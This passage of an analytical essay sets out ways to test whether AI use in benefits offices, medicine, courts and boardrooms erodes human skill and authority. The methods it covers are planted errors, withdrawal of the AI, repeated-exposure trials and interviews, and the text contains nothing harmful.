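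Planted errors can also hurt real people. If an officer misses a false recommendation to refuse a real claim, the claimant may be unable to pay the rent. The office should therefore use invented claimants or altered copies of closed files, and make sure that no payment or letter can result. Even these files take time from real claimants, since 50 files at two hours each would use 100 hours. Staff should know that the office plants errors, but not which files contain them. It would also be unfair to discipline an officer for missing three out of four planted errors, because such a small sample is weak evidence about any one person.

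### Taking the AI away

Officers who catch the AI's errors may still be unable to do the work without it, and an outage can test this. Suppose two benefits offices use AI on every claim, and both lose it for a week. One decides 270 of its usual 300 claims, and appeals later overturn no more of them than normal. The other decides 40 and postpones the rest. Their usage counts were equal before the outage and both fell to zero during it, but the first office was much better able to stop using the AI.

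A short outage is a limited test. The second office may have judged that its claims could wait a week. Experienced officers may also manage well because they learned the job before the AI arrived, while recent recruits would struggle. A planned withdrawal of the AI could last longer and include both groups. It would also help organisations follow RAND's recommendation to assess whether they could restore human decision-making.

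The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

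A drop of six percentage points would matter a great deal to patients, but the study does not establish that AI caused it. The centres did not randomly choose who would have a colonoscopy without AI, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The study also did not track a comparison group over the same months, made up of doctors who had never used AI. Losing some skill at spotting adenomas would make doctors more dependent on the software, but they would still have the right to decide on treatment and might still exercise that right.

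Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose an experiment that would provide the missing comparison. Some people always have the AI's help, some never do, some start at different times and some stop at different times. With invented results for benefits officers, the comparison might look like this:

| Officers | Correct decisions |
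|---|---|
| Never had AI | 80% |
| Receive AI for the first time today | 88% |
| Have had AI all year and still do | 85% |
| Had AI all year and lose it today | 74% |

AI raises accuracy by eight points at first. The gain then shrinks to five, perhaps because officers have stopped checking its output or begun to ignore it. When they lose the AI, they do six points worse than colleagues who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi call this difference the skilling effect, and a negative value suggests lost skill. A trial that compared only officers who always had AI with those who never did would show the five-point gain but not the six-point deficit.

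The design also deals with a weakness in trials that withhold AI from random cases, as Dane County's did. If an officer sees the AI's output on only half of her claims, she may rely on it less than if she saw it on all of them. Her habits from the assisted claims may also carry over to the rest. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour. They note that a test in Dane County found no spillovers between cases, although it may have been too weak to detect them.

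The experiment needs many participants because it divides them among many schedules. It also assumes that one person's access to AI does not affect another's decisions, which may not be true in a shared office. An officer who loses access could ask a colleague to run a claim through the AI for her. To learn whether a whole institution could do without AI, researchers would have to withdraw it from entire offices, and few governments would agree to that for long.

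### Which premise each test bears on

The tests address different parts of the argument that more AI usage means less human authority:

| Test | What it can help establish | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the output | Whether the AI's output settles decisions that people would have made differently | Changes that cancel out, and influence through summaries or rules |
| Recording a judgement first | The same, for each individual decision | How people behave when nobody asks for their view first |
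| Planting errors | Whether people keep enough control to notice and refuse a bad output | Fear of blame, and errors that nobody thought to plant |
| Taking the AI away | Whether people could stop using the AI | Gradual changes that a short withdrawal does not reveal |

Withholding the AI's output also helps show whether the recorded uses affect decisions at all. If decisions look the same without it, even after researchers check for changes that cancel out, people may be using the AI only to edit their letters. No experiment can settle whether a particular loss of control counts as disempowerment.

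### Decisions that no trial can reach

Trials work best when an institution makes many similar decisions. A company that considers four takeovers in ten years could withhold its AI's advice from the board on two of them, chosen at random. Suppose the advice on the other two was favourable and the company bid only for those. Even this result, the most striking possible, would happen by chance one time in six if the advice had no effect, because there are six ways to choose two takeovers out of four.

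Political and strategic decisions are also hard to study in trials. A government can't reasonably randomize whether its ministers see an intelligence assessment before a war. A cabinet may spend months bargaining over a budget, so there is no single moment at which to hide the AI's output. When an AI company decides whether to train a more powerful model, its rivals may respond, so the next decision will not be comparable. Trials will therefore provide the weakest evidence about some of the decisions that matter most for gradual disempowerment.

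Interviews and case histories can provide some evidence in these cases. They also help alongside trials, because a change in averages does not show people's reasons. For example, Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews to learn whether a fading benefit comes from trusting the AI too much or from ignoring it.

Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a Dane County hearing in which the prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail for a man with three pending cases, and his lawyer asked for a signature bond. The commissioner called it a close call and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". This short case history suggests that the score mattered most when he was undecided, which the trial's averages could not show. But he may already have been leaning towards a signature bond and mentioned the score to justify it.

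Interviewers can reduce this problem by asking about a specific recent decision, what the person intended before seeing the AI's output, and what they would have needed to reject it. They should also interview people who lost the argument or chose not to raise one. These people, like Bachrach and Baratz's silent professor, may be able to explain why the minutes show no conflict. But even honest answers can be wrong. Most recruiters in the Philippine experiment did not expect AI interviews to lead to more job offers, so they would have been unreliable sources on how the AI influenced their own decisions.

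Documents written at the time are a useful check on memory. Suppose a city council sells its water company after reading an options paper that officials drafted with AI. If a memo written before the paper recommends the sale, the AI probably did not decide the outcome. If the first draft includes a plan to keep the company and borrow for repairs, that plan is missing from the next draft, and no official can say why, the AI may have shaped the choice before any councillor saw the paper. An investigator would then want the prompts and every version of the paper, and would ask whether opponents of the sale could have commissioned their own analysis before the vote.
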